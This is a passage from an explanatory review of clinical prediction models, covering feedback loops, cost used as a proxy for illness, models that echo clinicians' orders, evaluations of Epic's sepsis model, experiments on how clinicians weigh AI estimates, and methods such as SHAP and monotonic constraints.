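The proofs cover a deliberately simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. They show that such harm is possible without extreme assumptions, but the paper contains no patient data, so it doesn't show how often the harm happens. The researchers point to a real practice with the same structure, in which doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Whether this is harmful depends on how much those patients would have gained from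 treatment, which an accurate prognosis doesn't show.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives another hypothetical case, about ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital withholds ECMO from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Fewer of them survive without it. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital won't be able to tell from its own records.

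The same problem can arise when doctors make predictions without a model. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss doctors who withdraw life support from a patient in a coma because they predict a poor outcome. The patient then dies, so the prediction looks correct whether or not it was.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to a random subset of caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. They also recommend models that estimate the outcome under each treatment. Such models need either large randomised trials or records of everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Medical records often omit some of these influences, since doctors also act on what they see at the bedside.

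### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Developers can also train a model to predict the wrong quantity. Need for care is hard to measure, so they often choose a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that uses health care costs as a proxy for need. Health systems use it to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, tools of this type assess about 200 million people in the United States each year.

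The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital, along with their costs, diagnoses and test results. They compared the health of patients with the same score. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

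The gap arises because the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, who have better access to care. In this sample, care cost an average of $7,540 a year for White patients, who had 1.2 active illnesses on average, and $8,442 for Black patients, who had 1.9. That is roughly $6,300 per illness for White patients and $4,400 for Black patients. Healthcare Dive reports that spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower, which must be a comparison between equally ill people, because average spending in the sample was higher for Black patients.

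Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that removing the disparity would raise the share of selected patients who are Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that they also retrained the algorithm on biological data instead of insurance claims, which reduced the bias by 84%.

Few clinicians would accept cost as a definition of illness, but the hospital's physicians don't seem to have corrected its effects. The hospital also referred everyone above the 55th percentile to their primary care physician, who could recommend the programme. Of the people in the programme, 18.2% were Black, compared with 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically. The two figures may not cover exactly the same patients, but they suggest that physicians changed the racial balance very little. This is understandable, since a physician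 who considers one patient at a time can't easily see that scores are too low for a whole group.

Clinicians' judgement can be a poor proxy too. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, studied knee pain from osteoarthritis. Black patients report more pain than White patients whose x-rays have the same severity grade, which had led some people to look for causes outside the knee, such as stress. The researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their x-rays, rather than radiologists' grades. The standard grades accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black and White patients, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The x-rays evidently contained signs related to pain that the grades didn't reflect, and a network trained to reproduce the grades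 would have learned to ignore those signs.

### Clues from clinicians' own actions

Medical records also show what clinicians suspect. A doctor who orders a troponin test is probably worried about a heart attack, and the order enters the record before the result does. A model can learn that patients with such orders often turn out to have had heart attacks. Its predictions will then be accurate but give the doctor no new information.

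*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) calls such information clinician-initiated data. The term covers diagnoses, prescriptions, referrals and non-routine test orders, but not test results. In earlier research cited in the paper, patients with an abnormal white blood cell count were, on average, more likely to be alive three years later than patients with a normal count from a test at an unusual hour. Tests at unusual hours were probably ordered because someone was worried about the patient.

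The researchers tested how well a model could perform based on clinicians' actions alone. They used billing records from 42.9 million stays of more than one day at 973 American hospitals. These records list the tests, drugs and services each patient received, but contain no test results, vital signs or notes. The model used charges from the day of admission, patient demographics and details of the provider. The researchers compared it with published models that used the full medical record.

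| Outcome | AUROC, billing records | AUROC, full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

In their summary, *Behind the paper*, the researchers report that the billing model had about 120 facts per patient and the full-record models about 217,000. They conclude that models with similar accuracy may be "looking over the shoulder" of the clinician, and that a model should exceed that accuracy before anyone claims it can guide decisions about individual patients.

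This is a useful benchmark, but it doesn't show what the full-record models learned, because two models can be about equally accurate for different reasons. Demographic and provider details alone captured most of the billing model's signal, and they have little to do with suspicion. The difference between the models is also larger than it looks for deaths, because the billing model puts about 11 in 100 pairs of patients in the wrong order, compared with 5 for the full-record models. The comparison is rough, since the full-record models came from only two hospitals.

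In a second test, a model trained only on heart attack patients predicted their outcomes better than the general billing model. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues think this is because the general model could not reliably infer the diagnosis from the orders. They may be right, but the specialised model might have done better simply because the same facts predict different outcomes in different diseases.

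A model that relies on test orders may continue to report a high risk of a dangerous condition after a doctor has ruled it out, because the order stays in the record even when the result is normal. If the doctor then orders more tests to find out why the reported risk is still high, the patient's record will look even more worrying.

### Two versions of the Epic sepsis model

The best way to test whether a model relies on clinicians' judgement is to exclude the predictions it made after clinicians had begun to act. Researchers have done this for a sepsis model made by Epic, which supplies medical record software to many American hospitals. The first version of the model was a regression whose predictors included antibiotics.

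Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians were already planning treatment. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers then calculated the sepsis prediction model's accuracy three times, each time using the highest score within the period being assessed.

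| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before sepsis criteria and any treatment order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 is of no use for judging an early warning, because it includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis. Counting only scores from before clinicians acted lowered the result from 0.62 to 0.47, which is no better than guessing.

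Borrowed judgement explains only part of that fall, because an earlier cut-off also gives any model less information about the patient. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic facts and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, which suggests that well over half of the Epic model's drop might have occurred without borrowed judgement. This split is approximate because nursing scores also partly reflect clinicians' judgement.

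An AUROC below 0.5 means that patients who developed sepsis tended to have slightly lower scores than those who did not. This odd result may come from how long each group's scores were tracked. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. If the analysis included the full stay for patients without sepsis, their scores had much longer to reach a high peak.

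In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which is built from decision trees and can be adjusted to each hospital's data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The second column below counts only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

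| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before clinicians' first order | Median warning before that order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

The warning times apply only to the sepsis cases the model caught, at a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases. At that threshold, 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

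The second version therefore seems to depend much less on clinicians' orders. Its small drop isn't directly comparable with the drop of 0.15 in the earlier study, because the two studies defined sepsis differently and only the earlier one counted fluids as a treatment order. But Wong and colleagues also ran the old version on the same patients, and the new one did better both before patients met the sepsis criteria and before clinicians' first order.

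These results still depend on clinicians in other ways. The study's definition of sepsis requires both a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated would count as not having it, and the model is partly predicting whom doctors will treat. The model was also sending live alerts during the study. An alert that led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics could have helped the patient meet the definition, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that sepsis rates did not rise after the new version arrived and that the old version had also been sending alerts.

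Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count. The model offered no usable warning for these patients, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

A model's measured AUROC also depends on which clinical order is used as the cutoff for counting predictions. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, counting only predictions made before orders for cultures and intravenous antibiotics did not lower a model's AUROC under one common definition of sepsis. Counting only those made before the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUROCs for the first version of Epic's sepsis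 model range from 0.47 to 0.83. Kamran and colleagues obtained a wider range at a single hospital by changing which predictions counted.

Even the official onset of sepsis may be too late to be a good target. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read case histories from eight real sepsis patients. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis. They may have been quicker to suspect sepsis in a survey than on a busy ward, but a model that warns four hours before the official onset could easily do so after a good doctor would have started treatment.

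### Checking what a model knew before clinicians acted

Developers already check for leakage, which is the use of information recorded after the time of prediction, such as a discharge code entered days later. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, point out that a model that relies on clinicians' judgement passes this check. If a doctor orders a lactate test at 10:00, a prediction at 10:05 can legitimately use the order, but the same model may be useless at 09:55, before the doctor has ordered the test.

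They want developers to check, before a hospital uses a model, whether the information behind its accuracy is available when clinicians most need help, and whether anyone has tested the model where that information is missing or different. Such testing matters when a model moves between hospitals. A lactate order is a strong clue that a patient is ill if the hospital orders the test only for patients who look ill, but it is no help if everyone in the emergency department gets the test.

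When a model is meant to warn clinicians early, Yang and colleagues recommend tracing where each important input comes from and deciding in advance which event will count as the first sign of clinical suspicion. Researchers should then test the model only on predictions made before that event, and repeat the test with other plausible events. Kamran and colleagues and Wong and colleagues did much of this.

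A developer who claims that a model recognised a change in the patient before the clinicians did needs stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues propose three further tests:

1. Independent reviewers read the record as it stood at successive times and judge whether a meaningful change was recognisable yet. They don't see the model's output or what happened later.
2. Researchers check whether the model's score matches the reviewers' judgements, and how many false alarms it produces.
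3. Researchers compare the time of the model's alert with the reviewers' judgements and with the clinicians' first recorded action.

Suppose reviewers find nothing wrong in a surgical patient's record at 02:00 but see a clear change at 06:00, and the doctor orders a scan at 11:00. An alert at 08:00 would support the claim that the model recognised the change three hours before the doctor acted. An alert at 01:00 would be a forecast, because there was nothing yet to recognise. An alert at 04:00 could be either, and one at noon would be too late because the doctor had already ordered the scan.

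Yang and colleagues propose this but do not try it on any patients. It would also be expensive, since experts would have to judge the same records many times. An order is also only the first explicit record of concern. A worried nurse may check a patient's pulse every 15 minutes for an hour before anyone places an order, and both the model and the reviewers could pick up on the extra readings in the record. The tests can therefore show that an alert came before a particular action, but not that it came before anyone was worried.

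### When agreement is an echo

Agreement between a model and a clinician is also less informative when the model relies on the clinician's judgement. In the earlier example of 100 patients, half of those flagged by both died, compared with 35% of everyone the clinician flagged, because the model's mistakes differed from the clinician's. But if the model flags patients because the clinician has already ordered tests for them, both will flag the same 20 people, and the death rate among them will still be 35%. The model's agreement then adds no information about their risk, although it may make the clinician more confident.

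High agreement in live use is therefore hard to interpret. Hospitalists at BJC HealthCare accepted 84% of the alerts from a model that uses almost every structured item in the record. If those items include orders that the hospitalists placed because they were worried, some of the agreement merely reflects their own earlier judgement. Nobody has measured how much. Researchers could test this by recalculating each patient's score from the data available before the first non-routine order and checking whether the score still matched the doctor's judgement.

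A risk score that reflects clinicians' existing concerns can still be useful to a doctor who doesn't know about them, such as one starting a night shift with 40 unfamiliar patients. It can summarise which patients worried the day team, but it is much less likely to identify a patient the team overlooked.

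## Experiments in which clinicians see the model's estimate

A doctor who accepts a model's alert may have reached the same conclusion independently or may have gone along with it. To find out which, researchers can show the model's estimate to some clinicians and not to others, or ask the same clinicians for their estimates before and after they see the model's. In most of these experiments, clinicians' estimates move towards the model's, but it is much less certain that they become more accurate.

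### More agreement without clearly better predictions

*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports a randomised trial called Perioperative ORACLE. In the trial, 89 anaesthesiologists and nurse anaesthetists who supported operations remotely reviewed the electronic records of 5,071 surgical patients. They predicted how likely each patient was to die within 30 days or to develop acute kidney injury within a week. For a random share of the patients, they also saw a model's predictions. Of the 5,071 patients, 98 died and 450 had a kidney injury.

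| | Without the model | With the model | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model on death (weighted kappa) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.17) |
| Agreement with the model on kidney injury (weighted kappa) | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) |
| AUROC for death | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.013 (−0.070 to 0.097) |
| AUROC for kidney injury | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.046 (−0.003 to 0.091) |

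Clinicians' agreement with the model clearly rose. The paper concludes that the model did not improve their performance, but this is slightly too strong for kidney injury, where the interval runs from no effect to a useful gain and where clinicians moved furthest towards the model. The trial included only 98 deaths, so it could have missed a sizeable improvement or decline in how well clinicians predicted death.

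ORACLE took place within a much larger trial of the remote support service itself. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* describes the hope that the remote team could use models to identify the patients who most needed its help. *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care* reports that the service made no difference to patients' outcomes. For example, kidney injury affected 7.0% of patients with remote support and 7.1% of those without.

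Agreement can rise while accuracy stays the same, as the earlier example of 100 patients with a kappa of 0.375 shows. Suppose the clinician sees the model's flags and adopts its rating for 10 of the 20 patients on whom they disagreed. The clinician removes five flags and adds five, and one patient in each group dies. Kappa rises to 0.69, but the clinician still catches 7 deaths with 20 flags. The clinician's flags also add less to the model's. Acting on a flag from either one used to catch 9 deaths with 30 patients flagged, and now catches 8 with 25.

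Something similar may happen over time in ordinary practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned which flags to trust, or begun checking less carefully. Patients' mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but mortality is too blunt a measure to show whether the readings became more accurate.

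### An early before-and-after study

Brennan, Puri and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Clinical Judgment with MySurgeryRisk Algorithm for Preoperative Risk Assessment*, asked 20 physicians at a Florida hospital to judge 150 past surgical cases. Each physician read 8 to 10 case summaries and rated the risk of each of six complications from 0 to 100. After seeing the model's scores and the facts that had contributed most to each, the physicians rated the risks again.

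| AUROC | Physicians before | Physicians after | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care for over 48 hours | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Ventilation for over 48 hours | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Cardiovascular complications | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Severe sepsis | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Death within 30 days | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The physicians improved a little on every outcome, but on five of the six they closed less than a third of the gap between themselves and the model. Only the gain for cardiovascular complications was statistically significant (p = 0.039). With six comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one such result roughly a quarter of the time. The researchers also counted how often physicians revised their estimates in the right direction, and by this measure the improvements for kidney injury and intensive care were significant.

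The study had no control group, so some of the improvement could come from thinking about a case twice. It also pooled the ratings of 20 people. If one physician's "40" means the same as another's "20", the pooled AUROC will understate how well each of them ranks patients. Seeing the model's scores could then raise the AUROC just by getting everyone to use the scale the same way.

Physicians also responded unevenly to the model's estimates. Among the patients who survived, physicians had rated the risk of death higher than the model did in 97 cases, and they lowered 65 of those ratings. Among those who died, they had rated it lower than the model did in 13 cases, and they raised only 5 of those ratings.

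### How a clinician should use a score

A clinician can see a better estimate, move towards it and still gain little, partly because combining two estimates correctly is hard, even for someone who trusts both.

The calculation is simplest in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A risk of 30% is odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Bayes' rule then gives

new odds = clinician's own odds × likelihood ratio of the model's estimate

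The likelihood ratio of a model's estimate is how many times more common that estimate is among patients who will have the outcome than among those who won't. It is difficult for clinicians to work out because they need the ratio among patients who already look the same to them, not among patients in general.

Suppose that 10% of the patients on a ward get worse. A doctor sees a high lactate result and puts one patient's risk at 30%. The model's estimate is also 30%. If the model used only the same lactate result, its estimate adds no information and the risk is still 30%. If it used independent evidence, such as a pattern in old blood tests, the two estimates together imply a higher risk. A risk of 30% is odds of 0.43, and the ward's 10% is odds of 0.11, so the model's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3.9. Multiplying the doctor's odds of 0.43 by this ratio gives odds of about 1.65, or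 a risk of 62%.

So the same pair of estimates can justify a final answer of 30% or 62%, depending on how much information the two share. A doctor who assumes they share none will count the lactate result twice. The mistake is easy to make because the score is a single number, and even a list of its main inputs doesn't show how much of the score rests on information the doctor has already considered.

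Double counting can even push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the model's inputs include the lactate and everything else the doctor has noticed, plus some reassuring results, and its estimate is 20%. The doctor should lower their estimate from 30% to 20%. But 20% is twice the ward's average, so a doctor who treats it as separate evidence will raise their estimate to 49%.

### Radiologists and AI probabilities

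In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether professionals make this mistake. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest x-rays from 324 past patients and state the probability of certain abnormalities. The radiologists read some x-rays with no other information, some with the patient's clinical history, some with an AI system's probabilities, and some with both. Some radiologists read the same x-ray with and without the AI's probabilities, usually at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could see how each person's estimate changed.

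Most of these conditions had no definitive test, so "accuracy" in this study means agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, with an AUROC of 0.85. A statistical combination of the AI's probability and the radiologist's own reading reached 0.88, so each may add some information that the other lacks.

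Seeing the AI's probability brought the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to it but did not improve their accuracy on average. The clinical history, which the AI had not used, reduced their average error by 4%.

Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. A radiologist who used the estimates correctly would not become less accurate at any level of probability, because they could ignore an uninformative estimate.

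The AI also seemed to worsen the assessments of radiologists who, on their own, had been confident that an abnormality was absent. This result is less convincing because an unusually confident first answer tends to be followed by a less confident one even without AI help. Grouping the cases by the AI's probability avoids that problem.

To explain the errors, the researchers fitted the equation

log odds of final estimate = *b* × (AI's evidence) + *d* × (log odds of own estimate)

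where the AI's evidence is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Someone who combines the two correctly has *b* = *d* = 1 and measures the AI's evidence after allowing for what they already know. The version that fitted best had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, with radiologists treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own. In other words, they gave the AI too little weight and also ignored the fact that both had looked at the same x-ray.

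In the example where the right answer is 20%, a doctor with those weights would move from 30% to 37%. A doctor who gave the AI full weight but double counted in the same way would reach 49%. So persuading radiologists to trust the AI more, without also teaching them about the overlap, could make some of their errors worse. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone who only underweights the AI always moves in the right direction, just not far enough, and so can't end up worse off. Double counting is therefore needed to explain why the AI did harm.

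The theory also predicts where the harm occurs. In about a quarter of readings, a radiologist who double counts should move the right way without overshooting, and the average error in these readings fell by 0.095, compared with an overall average error of 0.22. In another 22.5%, such a radiologist should move the wrong way, and the error rose by 0.042. In the rest, where overshooting was possible, it rose by 0.032. The fitted equation correctly predicts the direction of the change in all three groups but predicts a fall of only 0.018 in the first, so it predicts when the AI helps more accurately than how much it helps.

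Other studies also find that people give AI too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports this in a separate experiment. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), which used an online fact-checking task, traces it mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement rather than to distrust of the AI. That fits a reanalysis of the x-ray data, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from the AI. Neither experience nor skill at reading x-rays alone reliably predicted who would gain.

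The participants had learned how the system worked and how well it performed, passed a comprehension test and seen 50 examples of its output, so their errors were not simply due to a lack of preparation. Only 16% thought the system inaccurate. But they worked on old cases over a few sessions, and the experiment does not show whether months of use with feedback would correct the errors. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless the errors can be corrected this way, hospitals should usually give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

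### Better estimates, same decisions

In one experiment, seeing a model's estimate apparently made clinicians much more accurate. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, gave 51 American oncologists descriptions of three invented patients with advanced lung cancer. The oncologists estimated each patient's life expectancy in months, then saw a prediction from a hypothetical algorithm and estimated again. The researchers randomised only the form of the prediction, so the apparent improvement comes from comparing estimates made before and after the oncologists saw it.

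| What the oncologist saw | Accurate estimates |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 54.9% |
| Prognosis compared with the oncologist's other patients | 56.8% |
| Life expectancy in months | 82.3% |
| Both | 88.2% |

These figures measure how far the oncologists accepted the prediction, not whether it made them better at predicting survival. The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 33% of a figure derived from a published prognostic index, and the algorithm's prediction was a range centred on that same figure. For a patient with an expected 21 months, the oncologist saw "18 to 24 months" and any answer from 14 to 28 counted as accurate, so an oncologist who repeated the prediction was certain to be counted as accurate. Describing the patient as having "a poor prognosis" compared with other patients did not help, probably because it gives no number of months.

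The study is more informative about decisions. The oncologists also said whether they would discuss the patient's wishes for future care and whether they would refer the patient to palliative care. They changed about 1% of these recommendations after seeing the prediction. Physicians in the Maastricht trial also hardly ever changed their plans after seeing a risk score.

The oncologists may have wanted to be consistent with the answers they had given a minute earlier. They also had little reason to change their minds. Guidelines recommend both steps for all patients with cancer this advanced, whatever their life expectancy, and the oncologists had already recommended the discussion in 82% of cases and the referral in 70%. They had recommended these steps least often for patients with a good prognosis, and learning that a patient has about three years to live doesn't make palliative care seem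 more urgent.

### Experiments that found a benefit

Some experiments found that clinicians became more accurate. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a picture that highlighted the areas behind the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The neurosurgeons always read the scans without the AI first, so seeing them a second time may have contributed to the improvement. However, Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that reading order affected accuracy among their radiologists.

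*Machine learning augmented interventions in perioperative care* reviews randomised trials of machine-learning tools for surgical patients. One tool, which predicts low blood pressure, reduced the time patients spent with low blood pressure during surgery. Another, which monitors the body's response to pain, led to lower pain scores after surgery. The review found no significant effect on other outcomes. These tools may have had an effect when a general estimate of the risk of death did not because they identify problems that an anaesthetist can treat within minutes.

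In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, advice from a simulated AI improved clinicians' diagnoses of throat infections. But the clinicians saw only correct advice, so anyone who followed it was bound to improve. A real system is sometimes wrong, and its value depends partly on how clinicians respond to its errors.

### When the advice is wrong

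In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians descriptions of hospital patients that included chest images, and showed them predictions from either an accurate model or a deliberately biased one, with or without an explanation. According to Parikh and colleagues' summary of the results, accurate predictions improved clinicians' diagnoses, especially when they came with explanations. Explanations also modestly improved accuracy when the predictions were biased. That finding compares biased predictions with and without explanations, so it doesn't show that seeing a biased prediction helped clinicians.

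In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would notice from their own patients' outcomes that an AI system was wrong. In two online experiments, 223 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive. Physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, since both groups had the same chance of recovery.

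| | Drug works | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Drug's rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

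When the drug worked, fewer patients recovered because physicians followed the labels. The average physician gave it to about ten fewer of the 30 "less sensitive" patients than of the 30 "highly sensitive" ones. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so about five more patients per physician would have recovered if the physician had ignored the label.

The physicians had some excuse for believing the labels. Each saw the drug's effect in only about 27 patients from one group and 17 from the other. In samples that small, chance often produces a difference of 10 or 15 points even when the drug works equally well in both groups. Nobody had told the physicians the AI might be wrong, and they had no knowledge of the disease to check the labels against. The researchers accept that relying on the AI may have been reasonable in these circumstances.

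The ratings of the useless drug are harder to excuse. The average physician gave it to about 35 patients and withheld it from about 25, and the two groups recovered at the same rate, which is enough evidence to rule out anything like the effect they reported. Their rating of 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" group is close to the 70% who recovered, so some physicians may have judged the drug by how many of its recipients got better, without considering how many would have recovered anyway.

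The problem may not be specific to AI. The same researchers had found the same pattern among members of the public in an earlier version of the experiment, which did not present the labels as coming from an AI. In the first of the new experiments, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought the system was had a significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

Physicians can resist bad advice in other settings. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which physicians' diagnoses stayed equally accurate when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to the AI more. The physicians could check the advice against what they knew from practice, which they could not have done with an invented disease. Clinicians may be fairly good at rejecting a prediction that contradicts their knowledge, but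 much worse at noticing from a series of outcomes that a plausible prediction is wrong. They often need the second skill with risk scores, because an estimate of 12% when the true risk is 20% rarely looks absurd for any one patient.

Giving clinicians better information about the model's mistakes might help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that a warning reduced the bias that students picked up from a faulty AI in a similar task. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested 272 participants, whom they do not identify as clinicians, to compare five ways of describing an AI's performance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing how it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when it was confident and wrong. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, such a display would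 have shown that patients responded to the drug equally well whatever their label.

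## Building clinical knowledge into the model

In the experiments with radiologists and oncologists, the model stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from how people used it. An engineer can also change the model so that its estimates respect what clinicians have good reason to believe. For example, a constraint can stop a model from predicting a better outlook for a patient because the cancer is more advanced.

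Such changes often don't reduce measured accuracy. But when the altered model scores about the same as the original on the usual tests, those tests can't show that the alteration was right.

### Many models fit the same data

Underspecification means that many models fit the data equally well but make different predictions for individual patients. Suppose that only 20 of 10,000 patients have the most advanced stage of a cancer, and that by chance their survival rate is slightly higher than at the stage below. One model doesn't fit this chance difference and gives them a 45% chance of survival, while another fits it and gives them 58%. The two models have practically the same AUROC across all 10,000 patients.

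D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, used a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead to demonstrate the problem. Using records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, they trained 15 versions of the model, with three network designs and five random starting points for each. The versions performed almost equally well on ordinary test data, scoring 34.6 to 36.6 on an adjusted precision-recall measure.

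The researchers then altered the test records in ways that should matter little to a kidney. They shifted each patient's timeline to another time of day, and removed blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The scores fell and spread apart. Of two models that differed only in their random starting point, one reacted far more strongly, and the changes mostly flipped the two models' decisions at different moments. So chance had settled how far each model relied on the hospital's routines. (The alterations weren't perfectly neutral, since kidney function varies over the day and the other blood tests carry some information.)

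The asthma pattern was present in the pneumonia records, so any model that fits them well will contain it. With underspecification, the records don't determine which of several equally accurate models training will produce, and the same procedure could have produced a better-behaved one. D'Amour and colleagues found a hint of this in the kidney data, where a model trained without the time of day scored as well as the others. When models are equally accurate, clinical knowledge can help to choose between them.

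### Seeing what a model has learned

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one input. To draw one for cancer stage, a programmer sets every test patient's stage to the lowest value, keeps the other inputs unchanged and averages the model's predictions. The programmer then repeats this for each higher stage. If average predicted survival rises from one stage to the next, the model is associating more advanced cancer with better survival.

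The average can hide the fact that predicted risk rises for some patients and falls for others. The method also applies the model to people who are very unlikely to exist, such as a man with widespread cancer whose other results all point to early disease.

SHAP values explain a single prediction by dividing it among the inputs. Suppose a model's average prediction of survival is 75%. Learning only that a man is 80 lowers it to 65%. Learning only that he has a high level of PSA, a protein in the blood that prostate cancer can raise, lowers it to 70%. Learning both lowers it to 55%. Age therefore lowers the prediction by 10 points if it is added first and by 15 if it is added second, and its SHAP value is the average, −12.5. The value for PSA is −7.5. Adding both values to the average prediction of 75% gives this man's prediction of 55%. With more inputs, the calculation averages over every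 possible order.

A SHAP value shows how far an input moved one prediction, but not what the model would have predicted if that input had been worse.

### Constraints on the direction of risk

A monotonic constraint is a rule imposed in training that predicted risk may only rise, or only fall, as a given input rises. It is easy to add to boosted trees, a common type of model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. Each tree sorts patients into groups with a few yes-or-no questions and adds a number to each group's score.

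Suppose the score represents survival, which must not rise with stage. The program rejects any split on stage that would give the more advanced group the higher value. It also has to stop later splits from reversing this order. If a permitted split gives +0.10 to early stages and −0.20 to late ones, the program uses the midpoint, −0.05, as a limit. No later subdivision of the early group may fall below it, and no subdivision of the late group may rise above it. Every tree then follows the permitted direction, and so does their sum.

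The guarantee holds for every patient, not just on average, as long as the other inputs stay fixed. But a model in which stage has no effect also satisfies the constraint.

### Nine constraints for prostate cancer

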